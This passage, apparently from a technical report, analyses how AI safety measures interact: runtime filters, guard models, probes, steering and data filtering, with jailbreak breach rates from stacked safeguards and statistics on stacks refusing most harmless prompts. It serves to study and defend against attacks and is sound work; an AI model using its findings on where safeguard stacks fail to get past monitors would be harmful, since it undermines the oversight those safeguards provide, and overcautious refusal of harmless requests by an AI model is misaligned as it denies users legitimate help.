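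The log-rate scale removes this arithmetic limit, but it requires a much larger test. If the two strong measures are independent in Bliss's sense, the rate with both should be 0.025%, or one harmful answer in 4,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would then have a 78% chance of finding no harmful answers. If the true rate were four times as high, that chance would still be 37%, so finding none does little to distinguish the two rates. The analyst also cannot calculate the interaction on this scale from a result of zero, because zero has no logarithm.

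Grading errors can keep measured rates from falling to zero, which can create an apparent interaction on the log scale. Suppose the true rates of harmful answers are 40% with neither measure, 4% with either and 0.4% with both, as Bliss independence predicts. If the grader also marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the measured rates become 40.6%, 4.96% and 1.4%. The log-rate prediction from these measurements is 0.6%, so the combination appears to let through more than twice as many harmful answers as predicted. On the percentage-point scale, the same error shrinks the interaction term by only 1%.

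A floor can also hide an interaction. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* describes a memory experiment in which 9 of the 20 participants who had studied the material only twice scored zero after a week. Their scores could not fall further, so the experiment may have missed faster forgetting in this group.

The same problem occurs at the top of the scale. When testers allow many attempts per request, the breach rate can approach 100%, as it did for Vicuna. The table shows two measures that each divide the odds of a breach by 10, first against an attack that nearly always succeeds and then against a weaker one.

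| Rate with neither | Rate with either | Rate with both | Additive prediction | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 50% | 83% | −33 points |
| 40% | 6.25% | 0.7% | −27.5% | +28.2 points |

Against the strong attack, each measure alone looks nearly useless, but the two together look far better than the sum of their separate effects. Against the weak attack, they look like substitutes. The measures are the same in both rows, and they do not interact on the log-odds scale in either.

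### Interactions that no rescaling removes

*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) defines an interaction as removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Such a transformation always exists for two measures if each lowers the rate both with and without the other. For example, suppose the rate is 40% with neither measure, 20% with either alone and 19% with both. Any increasing function that maps 40% to 2, 20% to 1 and 19% to 0 makes the effects additive, because each measure then lowers the score by 1 whether or not the other is present.

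But on that scale, the one percentage point between 19% and 20% counts as much as the twenty points between 20% and 40%. Few developers would accept this as a measure of safety. *Interpretation of interaction* makes a similar point about taking cube roots, which might remove an interaction but would give a result that is hard to interpret unless the original quantity was a volume. So being able to remove an interaction by changing the scale is not a reason to ignore it.

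A sign reversal is not removable by any rescaling that preserves the order of the rates. The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose that a filter helps when used alone, so Y01 < Y00, but does harm after refusal training, so Y11 > Y10.
2. Let f be any strictly increasing function of the rate. Because f preserves order, f(Y01) − f(Y00) is negative and f(Y11) − f(Y10) is positive.
3. If there were no interaction on the new scale, these two differences would be equal. A negative number cannot equal a positive one, so the interaction remains.

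A strictly decreasing function, such as measuring harmless responses instead of harmful ones, flips both signs, so the conclusion is the same. A similar argument applies when one measure completely masks another, because the masked effect is zero on every such scale and the unmasked effect is not. In the earlier table of interaction types, some rescaling would remove the +6 points of magnitude epistasis, but none would remove the +15 or +20 points of sign epistasis. If a developer measures a reversal between data filtering and later training, it may still be due to chance, but it cannot be due to the choice of scale.

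Epidemiologists call such reversals qualitative interactions. VanderWeele and Knol describe a breast cancer trial that compared treatment with and without the drug tamoxifen. Treatment with tamoxifen did better in every group except patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, more of whom were free of disease after three years when their treatment did not include it. A doctor can act on this without choosing a scale, and the result matters even if there is enough of the drug for everyone.

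Removing interactions becomes harder with more measures, because a single function has to work for all of them. *The geometry of G × E*, a study of genes and environments, proves that a rising curve that only gets steeper can create interactions in just one direction relative to the separate effects, so no such curve can remove all the interactions from a dataset that has them in both directions. Log-odds are more flexible, because the curve that converts them into rates gets steeper up to 50% and flatter above it. This is how the measures in the table of strong and weak attacks could produce interaction terms of both signs.

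### Additive effects on a hidden trait

Geneticists use the name global epistasis for interactions that arise when effects add on a hidden trait and a curve converts that trait into the measured outcome. Fisher had noticed the problem and called it "metrical bias". Carlson, Andrews and Simons (2025), in *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics*, write the model in two lines:

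Λ = Λ0 + λ1x1 + λ2x2 + …

Y = g(Λ).

Λ is the hidden trait, each x is 1 if a mutation is present and 0 if not, each λ is a mutation's fixed effect, and g is a curve that only rises or only falls. In a protein, Λ might be the energy that keeps it folded. A mutation that weakens a very stable protein may have little visible effect, but the same loss of energy can make much of a less stable protein unfold.

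For a language model, Λ might be the log-odds of a harmful answer, and each safety measure might lower it by a fixed amount. The measures that divided the odds by 10 fit this additive model exactly.

A nonlinear scale can make a simple system appear to have many interactions. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) describes a simulation of sequences with eight sites, in which a hidden trait had only a few interactions between sites. An exponential function converted this trait into the measured outcome, and the resulting data appeared to contain many more interactions. A method that learned only how to rank the sequences could recover the hidden trait.

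A rising curve does not change which of two values is larger, so Carlson and colleagues use rankings to test for direct interactions without estimating the curve. If mutations have additive effects on a single hidden trait, they should rank in the same order on every genetic background, apart from measurement error. A developer could apply the same check to three versions of refusal training. Suppose they give harmful-output rates of 12%, 15% and 20% without a filter, and 6%, 9% and 8% with one. The second and third versions have changed places. Unless this is measurement error, one hidden trait with additive effects cannot explain the results.

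The check is weakest near a floor or ceiling, where the curve is nearly flat and small errors can change the order. In Carlson and colleagues' simulations, their method was least able to detect interactions between pairs of very harmful or very beneficial mutations.

A change of order may also mean that there are two hidden traits. Carlson and colleagues give the example of GB1, part of a bacterial protein, whose binding to an antibody depends on both its folding and its binding energy. A mutation that weakens binding does more harm when another has already made the protein unstable, even if the two do not interact directly. A language model might similarly have one trait for how much it knows about a dangerous subject and another for how readily it answers. Data filtering would mainly act on the first and refusal training on the second, so a single curve might not fit both.

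Geneticists sometimes use the term network epistasis for interactions that no such curve can remove. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) explains that global epistasis allows only one best combination, which can be found by choosing the best option at each site, while network epistasis makes it much harder to predict from a few measurements because the number of quantities to estimate grows with the number of pairs. But the distinction does not always identify a mechanism, because many small interactions can together produce data that look like a smooth curve.

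If the curve rises and then falls, additive effects on a hidden trait can produce a sign reversal. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) describes a trait with an ideal value, where a mutation helps an organism below that value and harms one above it. A model's caution also has an ideal value if the score penalizes refusals of harmless requests, as in the earlier example of a filter's threshold. Suppose the ideal is 1.2 units above the model's starting level and each of two measures adds 1 unit. Either measure alone brings the model close to the ideal, but both together overshoot it, so adding the second measure lowers the score. The proof about sign reversals still holds, because it covers only functions that preserve or reverse order. The effects add on the caution scale, but no order-preserving change to the score would make them add on the score's scale.

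### Counting the harms prevented

Percentage points have an advantage over the other scales because they convert directly into numbers of people or events. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. With 100 doses, a doctor could cure three more people in the first group or five more in the second. But the drug multiplies the chance of a cure by 2.5 in the first group and by only 2.25 in the second, so a doctor who went by ratios would treat the wrong group. Similarly, in the asbestos data, removing asbestos prevents more cases among smokers, although the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among non-smokers.

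The output filter gives a similar result. Suppose a company can run it on only one of two models, each of which receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. On the model without refusal training, the filter lowers the rate of harmful answers from 30% to 18%, which prevents 120 a day. On the refusal-trained model, it lowers the rate from 12% to 6%, which prevents 60. The filter removes a larger share of the harmful answers from the refusal-trained model (50% against 40%) but prevents twice as many on the model without refusal training. This comparison assumes that the test prompts resemble real requests and that all harmful answers are equally serious.

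Epidemiologists have not always followed this argument. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading journals. Of these studies, 61% assessed interactions, but only one reported a measure on the additive scale. They suspect the main reason is convenience, because standard software for logistic regression reports interactions as ratios of odds. According to Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), recent work favours the additive scale, partly because it is relevant to preventing disease.

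Ratios also have advantages. A logistic model cannot predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. Ratios may also carry over better from one setting to another. VanderWeele and Knol cite a survey of 125 meta-analyses in which the effect of a treatment varied detectably between studies in 47% of cases when measured as a difference in risk, and in 35% when measured as an odds ratio. They caution that the gap may only reflect differences in statistical power. But if safety measures behave similarly, a developer would do better to use ratios to predict results on new prompts with a different starting rate. For example, a filter that halves a rate of 40% might also halve a rate of 10%, but it could not remove 20 points from both.

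VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both the additive and the multiplicative scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for outcomes with a lower and an upper limit, and at least two scales when the right one is uncertain. A developer could use log-odds or Bliss independence to predict the rate for an untested pair of safety measures, then convert the result into percentage points to decide whether the second measure prevents enough harm to justify adding it.

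## When runtime filters overlap or change each other's inputs

Two runtime filters in front of the same model are the easiest pair of safety measures to predict. If each filter only blocks, the interaction term in percentage points equals their overlap, the share of prompts whose harmful answers each filter would stop on its own. But many safeguards do more than block. Some rewrite the prompt or change how the model produces its answer, so the next safeguard receives different text than it did when tested alone.

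### The interaction term as an overlap

Suppose a model without filters gives harmful answers to a share h of test prompts. Filter A alone stops a share a of these prompts, filter B alone stops a share b, and the overlap is c.

1. With A alone, the harmful-output rate is h − a. With B alone, it is h − b.
2. Together the filters stop a + b − c, because adding a and b counts the overlap twice. The rate with both is therefore h − a − b + c.
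3. The interaction term is (h − a − b + c) − (h − a) − (h − b) + h, which simplifies to c.

For example, suppose the rate is 30% without filters, filter A alone removes 18 points, and filter B alone removes 12. The overlap can be anything from 0 to 12 points.

| How the filters relate | Overlap | Rate with both | Effect of adding B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop different harmful answers | 0 points | 0% | −12 points |
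| They are independent | ab/h = 7.2 points | 7.2% | −4.8 points |
| A stops everything that B stops | 12 points | 12% | None |

With no overlap, the effects add. Independence here means Bliss independence, so B stops 40% of the harmful answers with or without A. In the last row, A is a full substitute for B, so a developer who already has A gains nothing from B, though one who already has B still gains 6 points from A.

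An overlap cannot be negative, so two filters that only block cannot lower the rate by more than the additive prediction. Adding a filter also cannot raise the rate. If a test shows either effect, the cause may be chance, or one measure may have changed the other's inputs.

Another possible cause is the number of attempts. The derivation assumes one attempt per prompt. When one success out of several attempts counts as a breach, one attempt may get past A and another past B, while none gets past both. Luo and Han report an example in which Vicuna faced an attack that allowed eighty attempts per request. The breach rate was 91% with no filter, 94% with PromptGuard, 60% with WildGuard and 43% with both. PromptGuard alone did not lower the breach rate (the rise from 91% to 94% is presumably chance), but adding it to WildGuard lowered the rate by 17 points. The interaction term is −20 points.

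The formula also works when one of the "filters" is the model's own tendency to refuse. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed the input filter Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Of 720 harmful prompts, the model refused 193 on its own, and the filter blocked 698. With the filter in place, the model answered 17. The overlap is therefore 193 + 698 − 720 + 17 = 188, so the filter blocked all but five of the prompts that the model refused on its own.

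The overlap is not strong evidence that the filter and the model recognise the same harmful prompts. A filter that blocks 97% of harmful prompts will overlap heavily with almost any other safeguard. Even if the filter and the model were independent, the expected overlap would be 193 × 698/720, or about 187. The counts also treat every answer as a failure, although one of the researchers checked 40 of the unfiltered model's answers and found that only 34 were harmful.

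### Why unrelated filters can look correlated

Another common way to describe shared failures is by their correlation. Let p1 and p2 be the breach rates with each filter alone, measured on the same prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between the two filters' failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the rate at which both fail as

p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

This identity follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes is the rate at which both occur minus the product of their separate rates. Dividing the covariance by the product of the outcomes' standard deviations (the square root in the formula) gives ρ. If ρ is zero, the developer can multiply the two breach rates to get the rate at which both filters are breached.

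Zero correlation between filters' failures is the wrong benchmark when the model sometimes gives a harmless answer without them. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, attacks breached the undefended model on 73.5% of prompts, and two of the safeguards blocked none of those prompts. The breach rate was therefore 73.5% with either safeguard and would be 73.5% with both, but the zero-correlation benchmark multiplies the two rates and predicts 54%. The safeguards' failures have a correlation of exactly 1, which suggests a shared weakness, but they match only because both safeguards leave the model's own behaviour unchanged. The safeguards have zero overlap in what they block because neither blocked anything.

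Dividing by the undefended rate, h, corrects this. The prediction for independent filters is p1p2/h, and here 0.735 × 0.735/0.735 gives the correct 73.5%. The same problem affects filters that work. In the table above, the breach rates with each filter alone are 12% and 18%. Multiplying them gives 2.2%, but independent filters would leave a breach rate of 7.2%. The correlation between their failures would be about 0.40 even though the filters have nothing in common.

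No correction is necessary if every test case would cause harm without a filter, because h is then 100%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested such cases with gates, which check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it runs. Of 560 actions that a gate should block, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

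The rules were slightly less accurate than the second judge but worked much better in combination with the first. Yang also found that a more accurate filter does not necessarily add more to a combination. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A list of 50 patterns caught a few of the actions that the judges had let through, even though it missed 85.7% of the actions when used alone.

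These results describe a fixed set of actions, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The rules missed 52.9% on an outside dataset that they did not target, and their failures there were no longer close to independent of the judges' failures. Some actions are also harder to recognise than others, which Yang estimates accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' agreement, depending on the method.

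### Hard requests and shared weaknesses

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared failures under attack, using seven safeguards and 100 harmful requests. Their main test model was Vicuna-7B, and they repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another older open model with stronger safety training. The safeguards were:

- two filters that check the wording of the prompt, one by how probable the text is and the other by unusual tokens
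- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations at an early and a middle layer
- a guard model, a separate language model that checks both prompt and answer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator, which runs the model on four altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority, whether that is to refuse or comply.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack to search for a successful prompt for each request, and ran the search three times with different random seeds. They distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse.

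- The first is whether the same requests are vulnerable when the attack targets each safeguard separately. The request stays the same, but the prompts differ.
- Another is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. The correlation identity applies only to this quantity.
- The last is the breach rate when the attack targets the whole stack, which is what a developer needs to know.

None of these can replace another. For example, two safeguards might each be vulnerable on every request, but only to prompts that the other would block.

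For requests, the fifteen pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on the undefended model and compared which requests succeeded. The correlations between these runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and averaged 0.620, only 0.026 below the highest pair. The study therefore found no evidence that any pair fails together more often than two attacks on an undefended model succeed together.

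Safeguards' failures are probably correlated because some requests are harder than others to get a model to answer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often the attack breached the undefended model on each request, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The drop was only 34% for Llama-2, where the attack rarely succeeded and the control was too unstable to be useful, so 71% is not a general estimate. The remaining correlation does not establish that the safeguards share a weakness, because the measure of difficulty, based on three runs, is imperfect.

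To measure whether safeguards failed on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed passed 800 prompts from all the searches through every safeguard. The probability filter and the early-layer probe were the two that blocked nothing in the earlier example. The unusual-token filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786. For pairs in which at most one safeguard changed how the model produced its answer, the correlation depended almost entirely on how much each safeguard did. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in these comparisons to expose filters that do nothing.

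Averaging over different attacks can mislead in the same way. In Luo and Han's results, PromptGuard and WildGuard together did better than independence predicts, although their averages seemed to show more overlap. The averages were misleading because both filters stopped some attacks almost completely and struggled with the same one. Multiplying their rates separately for each attack and model, and only then averaging, predicts that 17.8% of breaches would remain, compared with the observed 13.3%. The pair probably beat this prediction because a request had to survive only one of many attempts to count as a breach.

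### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a stack's breach rate by counting the requests for which the attack breached every member when targeting each one separately. They then attacked the assembled stack.

| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted breach rate | Measured breach rate | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two wording filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
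| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The prediction was too optimistic for the six-layer stack and for all four pairs tested. None of the pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack improved on its best member by about 7 points, but the prediction from the separate tests was 17. On Llama-2, the stack had a breach rate of 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3% and 5.3% for its best member alone. The guard model blocked so much that testing all seven safeguards together could not show whether the result differed from the prediction.

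At least part of the gap comes from the prediction method, although Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interactions between safeguards. The two wording filters blocked almost none of these attack prompts, so together they should leave roughly the undefended breach rate of 74%, and they did. The prediction was lower because it required two separate random searches to succeed on the same request. Applying the correlation identity to two runs against the undefended model, with a breach rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.620, gives 67%, so the method would underestimate the breach rate by about 7 points even with no safeguards. A prediction for six safeguards requires six searches to succeed, which makes the error larger. The 10-point gap for the six-layer stack is therefore good evidence against predicting breach rates this way, but weak evidence that the safeguards interfered with each other.

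The results also depend on the attack. The guard model lowered the breach rate from 74% to 3% against the main attack, but its breach rate was 19% against another attack with about one thirtieth of the search budget. The other six safeguards all had lower breach rates against the smaller attack than against the main one. A developer who multiplied a guard model's breach rate under one attack by another filter's rate under a different attack could badly misestimate their combined breach rate, even if the filters were independent.

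### Refusals that no safeguard causes alone

Harmless prompts give clearer evidence of interactions because testing them involves no random search for an attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful requests. Vicuna refused 8 of them with no safeguards and between 8 and 39 with a single safeguard. At least one safeguard, used alone, caused a refusal on 60 prompts, so the stack was predicted to refuse 60. It refused 83, including all 60 of these and 23 that no safeguard alone had caused the model to refuse. All three replicates gave the same result.

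Those 23 refusals probably came from the two safeguards that change how the model answers, because filters that only block could not produce them. Suppose the aggregator makes four altered copies of a harmless prompt and the model refuses one of them. The majority complies, so the user gets an answer. Now suppose the system prompt makes the model slightly more cautious, so that it still answers the original prompt but refuses three of the altered copies. The majority now refuses, so the user gets a refusal that neither safeguard would have caused alone.

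The stack refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts (99.5%), compared with a predicted 90%. On Llama-2, the refusal rate was 100% on both sets, but the predicted rate was also 100%, so this result provides little evidence about interactions.

Overlap in filters' false refusals is useful to a developer, unlike overlap in the harmful answers they stop. If two filters block the same harmless prompts, adding the second causes no further false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated that seven independent safeguards would refuse 81% of the harmless prompts, well above the 60% from combining their separate results, and concluded that their false refusals overlap. However, this calculation counts the model's own refusals seven times. If all seven safeguards leave the model's 8 refusals in place and are independent on the other 92 prompts, the predicted rate is about 68%. The overlap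 is therefore smaller than the 81% figure suggests, and the assembled stack's actual refusal rate of 83% is well above the corrected prediction.

A safeguard that changes how the model answers can also interact with the model's safety training. On the prompts from the search against the aggregator, adding the aggregator lowered the breach rate from 74% to 60% on Vicuna but raised it from 42% to 53% on Llama-2. A majority vote can raise the breach rate if small changes to the prompt disrupt the model's refusals more than they disrupt the attack. The opposite effects on the two models would be a sign reversal, but the increase on Llama-2 was not statistically significant, and the models differ in more than their safety training.

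### When combinations do better than expected

Luo and Han reached a more favourable conclusion about combining safeguards. They began with 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested selected combinations against five representative attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Two input filters cut breaches by 82.3% on average, and two output filters cut them by 83.7%. All four filters together cut them by 94.6%. The output filters therefore removed about two thirds of the breaches that the input filters left.

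Multiplying the rates for each attack predicts that 3.7% of breaches would remain. The observed figure was 5.4%, so the two pairs of filters overlapped slightly more than independent filters would. The input filters alone stopped two of the five attacks completely. But when the output filters were also present, 1% to 3% of attempts using those two attacks succeeded. Adding an output filter cannot let through a prompt that an input filter has already blocked, so the runs must have differed in some other way.

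Luo and Han's results differ from Alotaibi and Ahmed's partly because the two studies used different attacks. Luo and Han chose the attacks that worked best on undefended models, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed used an attack that searched for prompts that would get past the particular safeguard or stack being tested. Four of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards blocked almost nothing under that attack, so there was little protection to combine. Luo and Han also discarded defences that made the model's ordinary answers much worse.

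In one study, a self-reminder, which is an instruction to the model to behave responsibly, cut breaches by 18.1% on its own. Adding it to input filters increased the reduction in breaches from 82.3% to 85.6%, but adding it to output filters left the reduction at 83.7%. This is possibly because the input filters check the original prompt, before the reminder changes anything, while the output filters check an answer that the reminder has influenced. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the reminder would have added only about 2 points even if it and the output filters worked independently. The 83.7% is also an average over results that varied by attack and model. Adding the reminder to the output filters lowered the breach rate from 11% to 2% for one attack on GPT-3.5, but raised it from 4% to 10% for another attack on Vicuna. With only 100 requests per attack, the increase could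 be due to chance.

Much larger interactions appeared when both safeguards changed the prompt, one by adding the self-reminder and the other by adding examples of refusals. The table shows their breach rates against one attack.

| Safeguards | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Self-reminder | 96% | 100% |
| Examples of refusals | 99% | 100% |
| Self-reminder applied first, then examples | 78% | 99% |
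| Examples applied first, then self-reminder | 22% | 100% |

On GPT-3.5, the better order gives an interaction term of 22 − 96 − 99 + 100 = −73 percentage points, which overlap cannot explain. The same pair had no effect on Vicuna, and reversing the order on GPT-3.5 lost most of the benefit. The effects look additive when averaged over all five attacks and both models, but only because the average combines very different interactions. On that average, the better order cut breaches by 30.5%, almost exactly the sum of the two separate reductions, 12.1% and 18.1%.

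Luo and Han acknowledge that their method could miss pairs of defences that are weak alone but strong together, because they choose the best defences at each stage before combining stages.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, asked whether the way a defence works can predict which combinations will help. They tested defences on LLaVA-1.5, an older model that takes images as well as text, and divided them into those that made the model more likely to refuse any request and those that made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the smaller version of the model refused on one test set. It refused 6% with no added defence.

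| Defences combined | Refused with each alone | Additive prediction | Refused with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety prompts | 12% and 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Safety prompt and safety fine-tuning | 12% and 20% | 26% | 56% |
| Safety prompt and image caption | 12% and 9% | 15% | 34% |
| Safety prompt and caption that replaces the image | 12% and 16% | 22% | 96% |

Two safety prompts together did no better than one of them alone. Combining the safety prompt with fine-tuning did far better than adding their separate effects would predict, although Long and colleagues put both in the group that makes the model refuse more of everything. In these examples, combining different types of intervention mattered more than combining defences from different groups.

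The choice of scale explains part of the gain. Adding the effects of the prompt and fine-tuning on the log-odds scale predicts that the model would refuse 35% of the harmful requests, still well below the observed 56%. A filter that only blocks could not produce this result, but fine-tuning can change how the model responds to a safety prompt. The interaction was not consistent across tests, since on another test set the model with both measures refused 61% of harmful requests, against an additive prediction of 68%.

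The combination with the largest gain in the table also caused the largest drop in answers to harmless requests. The model answered 96% of these requests with the safety prompt alone and 95% with the caption alone, but only 25% with both. Much of the gain therefore came from refusing most requests, whether harmful or harmless.

### Keeping false refusals low

The rule for combining filters determines whether overlapping false alarms lower or raise the false refusal rate. Most stacks block a prompt if any filter flags it, so the false refusal rate is the sum of the filters' separate rates minus the overlap. A system can instead block a prompt only when two filters both flag it. Its false refusal rate is then the overlap alone, but it stops only the harmful answers that both filters would stop.

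A cascade saves computation by screening every conversation with a classifier that needs little compute and sending only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. Because the cascade blocks a conversation only if both classifiers flag it, the first can flag many harmless conversations without refusing them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses a probe of the model's activations in the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier in the second. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier picked up complementary signals, so combining their scores gave stronger protection than using either alone.

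The 0.05% shows that a system can combine several classifiers without refusing a large share of normal use. It is not directly comparable with the 83% from Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, because their harmless prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones and most ordinary traffic does not. Luo and Han tested two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Their recommended combinations of input and output safeguards refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, and cut breaches by 92% to 100%. A lighter pair of input filters refused 1.2% and cut breaches by 85% to 90%. Without added safeguards, neither model refused any of the harmless prompts.

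Cognetti and Krishnamachari's input filter raised refusals on a similar set of 250 harmless prompts from 3 to 27. The filter blocked 24 prompts that the model would have answered and none of the 3 that the model refused, so the false refusals added up. With so few refusals, there would also be almost no expected overlap if the filter and the model refused prompts independently.

They then tried to reduce these refusals by sending only borderline prompts for a further check. The filter blocked prompts with high risk scores and passed those with low scores to the model. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked the answer too. Checking the borderline answers, rather than letting them all through, cut the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 out of 720 but raised false refusals from 4 to 10 out of 250.

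Whether that second check is worthwhile depends on how much the developer could achieve by adjusting the first. When thresholds were set so that both systems refused 4% of harmless prompts, the model answered 4.6% of harmful prompts with the input filter alone and 3.9% with an output check added. This advantage disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The best settings for the two-stage system did not use the output check, so both systems answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of harmless ones.

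## How data filtering changes what later training can do

The effect of combining data filtering with other safety measures is harder to predict than that of adding a runtime filter, because data filtering changes the model itself. Fine-tuning and steering act on the model's internal representations, the patterns of activations that stand for things such as a subject or a tone of voice. The model learns these patterns from its training data, so filtering the data also changes the representations that fine-tuning and steering act on.

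During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. If the data contain many abusive posts, tracking whether a passage is abusive improves its predictions, so the model tends to develop a pattern of activations that represents abuse. Steering the model away from abuse requires such a pattern. Refusal training also depends on some internal difference between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. Filtering out harmful text may remove the examples from which the model would have learned that difference.

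Filtering can therefore reduce the need for a later measure, make that measure less effective, or make it easier to apply. Experiments have produced all three effects, and which one occurs seems to depend mainly on what data the developer removes.

### Clean data and weaker steering

The clearest sign reversal comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion weights, on C4 and posts from 4chan. C4 is a collection of web pages filtered to remove toxic and low-quality text, while 4chan is an anonymous forum known for its lack of restrictions. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, training two models with different random seeds on each mixture.

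They then gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a set of harmless statements and toxic ones aimed at 13 demographic groups. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 100. These are average scores rather than harmful-output rates, but the interaction term works the same way.

Steering shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model was writing. Attention heads are small components that relate words to each other, and these 30 were the ones whose activations best separated toxic from non-toxic text. In the table, clean data is the first measure and strong steering is the second.

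| | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% toxic data | Y00 = 49.50 | Y01 = 2.63 |
| Clean data | Y10 = 41.40 | Y11 = 19.82 |

Without steering, clean data lowers the toxicity score by 8.1 points, from 49.50 to 41.40. With strong steering, it raises the score by 17.2 points, from 2.63 to 19.82. If the two effects were additive, the combined score would be 41.40 + 2.63 − 49.50 = −5.47, so the interaction term is 19.82 + 5.47, or +25.3 points. This term had to be positive because scores cannot be negative. However, the reversal in the effect of clean data was not inevitable, and it would remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

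Steering lowers toxicity in both models, by 46.9 points with toxic training data and by 21.6 with clean data. The effect of clean data, however, changes sign, lowering toxicity without steering and raising it with steering. A developer who chose the training data by testing unsteered models would pick the clean data and, after steering, end up with a toxicity score of 19.82 instead of 2.63.

Li and colleagues found the same reversal with other measures, including a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

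| Later measure | Score with 10% toxic data | Score with clean data | Effect of clean data | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.50 | 41.40 | −8.1 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.62 | 39.27 | +1.7 | +9.8 |
| Prompt | 29.07 | 32.12 | +3.1 | +11.2 |
| Preference training | 27.45 | 38.86 | +11.4 | +19.5 |
| Weak steering | 16.25 | 36.30 | +20.1 | +28.2 |
| Strong steering | 2.63 | 19.82 | +17.2 | +25.3 |

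After supervised fine-tuning, the two models' scores differ by 1.7 points, which may be due to chance with only two seeds. The interaction is still large, because fine-tuning lowered the toxic-data model's score by 11.9 points and the clean-data model's by 2.1. On a second prompt set, Real Toxicity Prompts, the clean-data model again scored lower than the toxic-data model with no later measure, but higher with each later measure.

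The 10% mixture had the lowest toxicity after steering, so choosing it somewhat favours toxic data, but the reversal also appears with other mixtures. After preference training, the models with 5% to 20% toxic data scored between 26.9 and 33.9 on ToxiGen, all below the clean model's 38.9. With more than 10% toxic data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's level.

### Comparing models at the same loss

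Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering harmed the toxic-data model more, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. A model that writes less coherently may also get a lower toxicity score, so it is fairer to compare the models at settings where their losses are similar.

| Model and steering strength | Loss | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts |
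|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, weak | 2.63 | 36.30 | 24.83 |
| 10% toxic data, weak | 2.65 | 16.25 | 20.09 |
| Clean data, strong | 2.88 | 19.82 | 13.33 |
| 10% toxic data, medium | 2.85 | 8.19 | 14.28 |

With weak steering, the toxic-data model is less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. At the higher loss, it is still less toxic on ToxiGen, but the clean model scores about one point lower on Real Toxicity Prompts. Damaged text therefore accounts for part of the apparent benefit of strong steering, but not for the reversal on ToxiGen.

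A developer who cares about both toxicity and fluency should compare the models at equal loss before deciding which data to use, because that comparison is closer to the choice the developer faces. Comparing them at equal steering strength shows how two fixed settings interact.

### Entangled features

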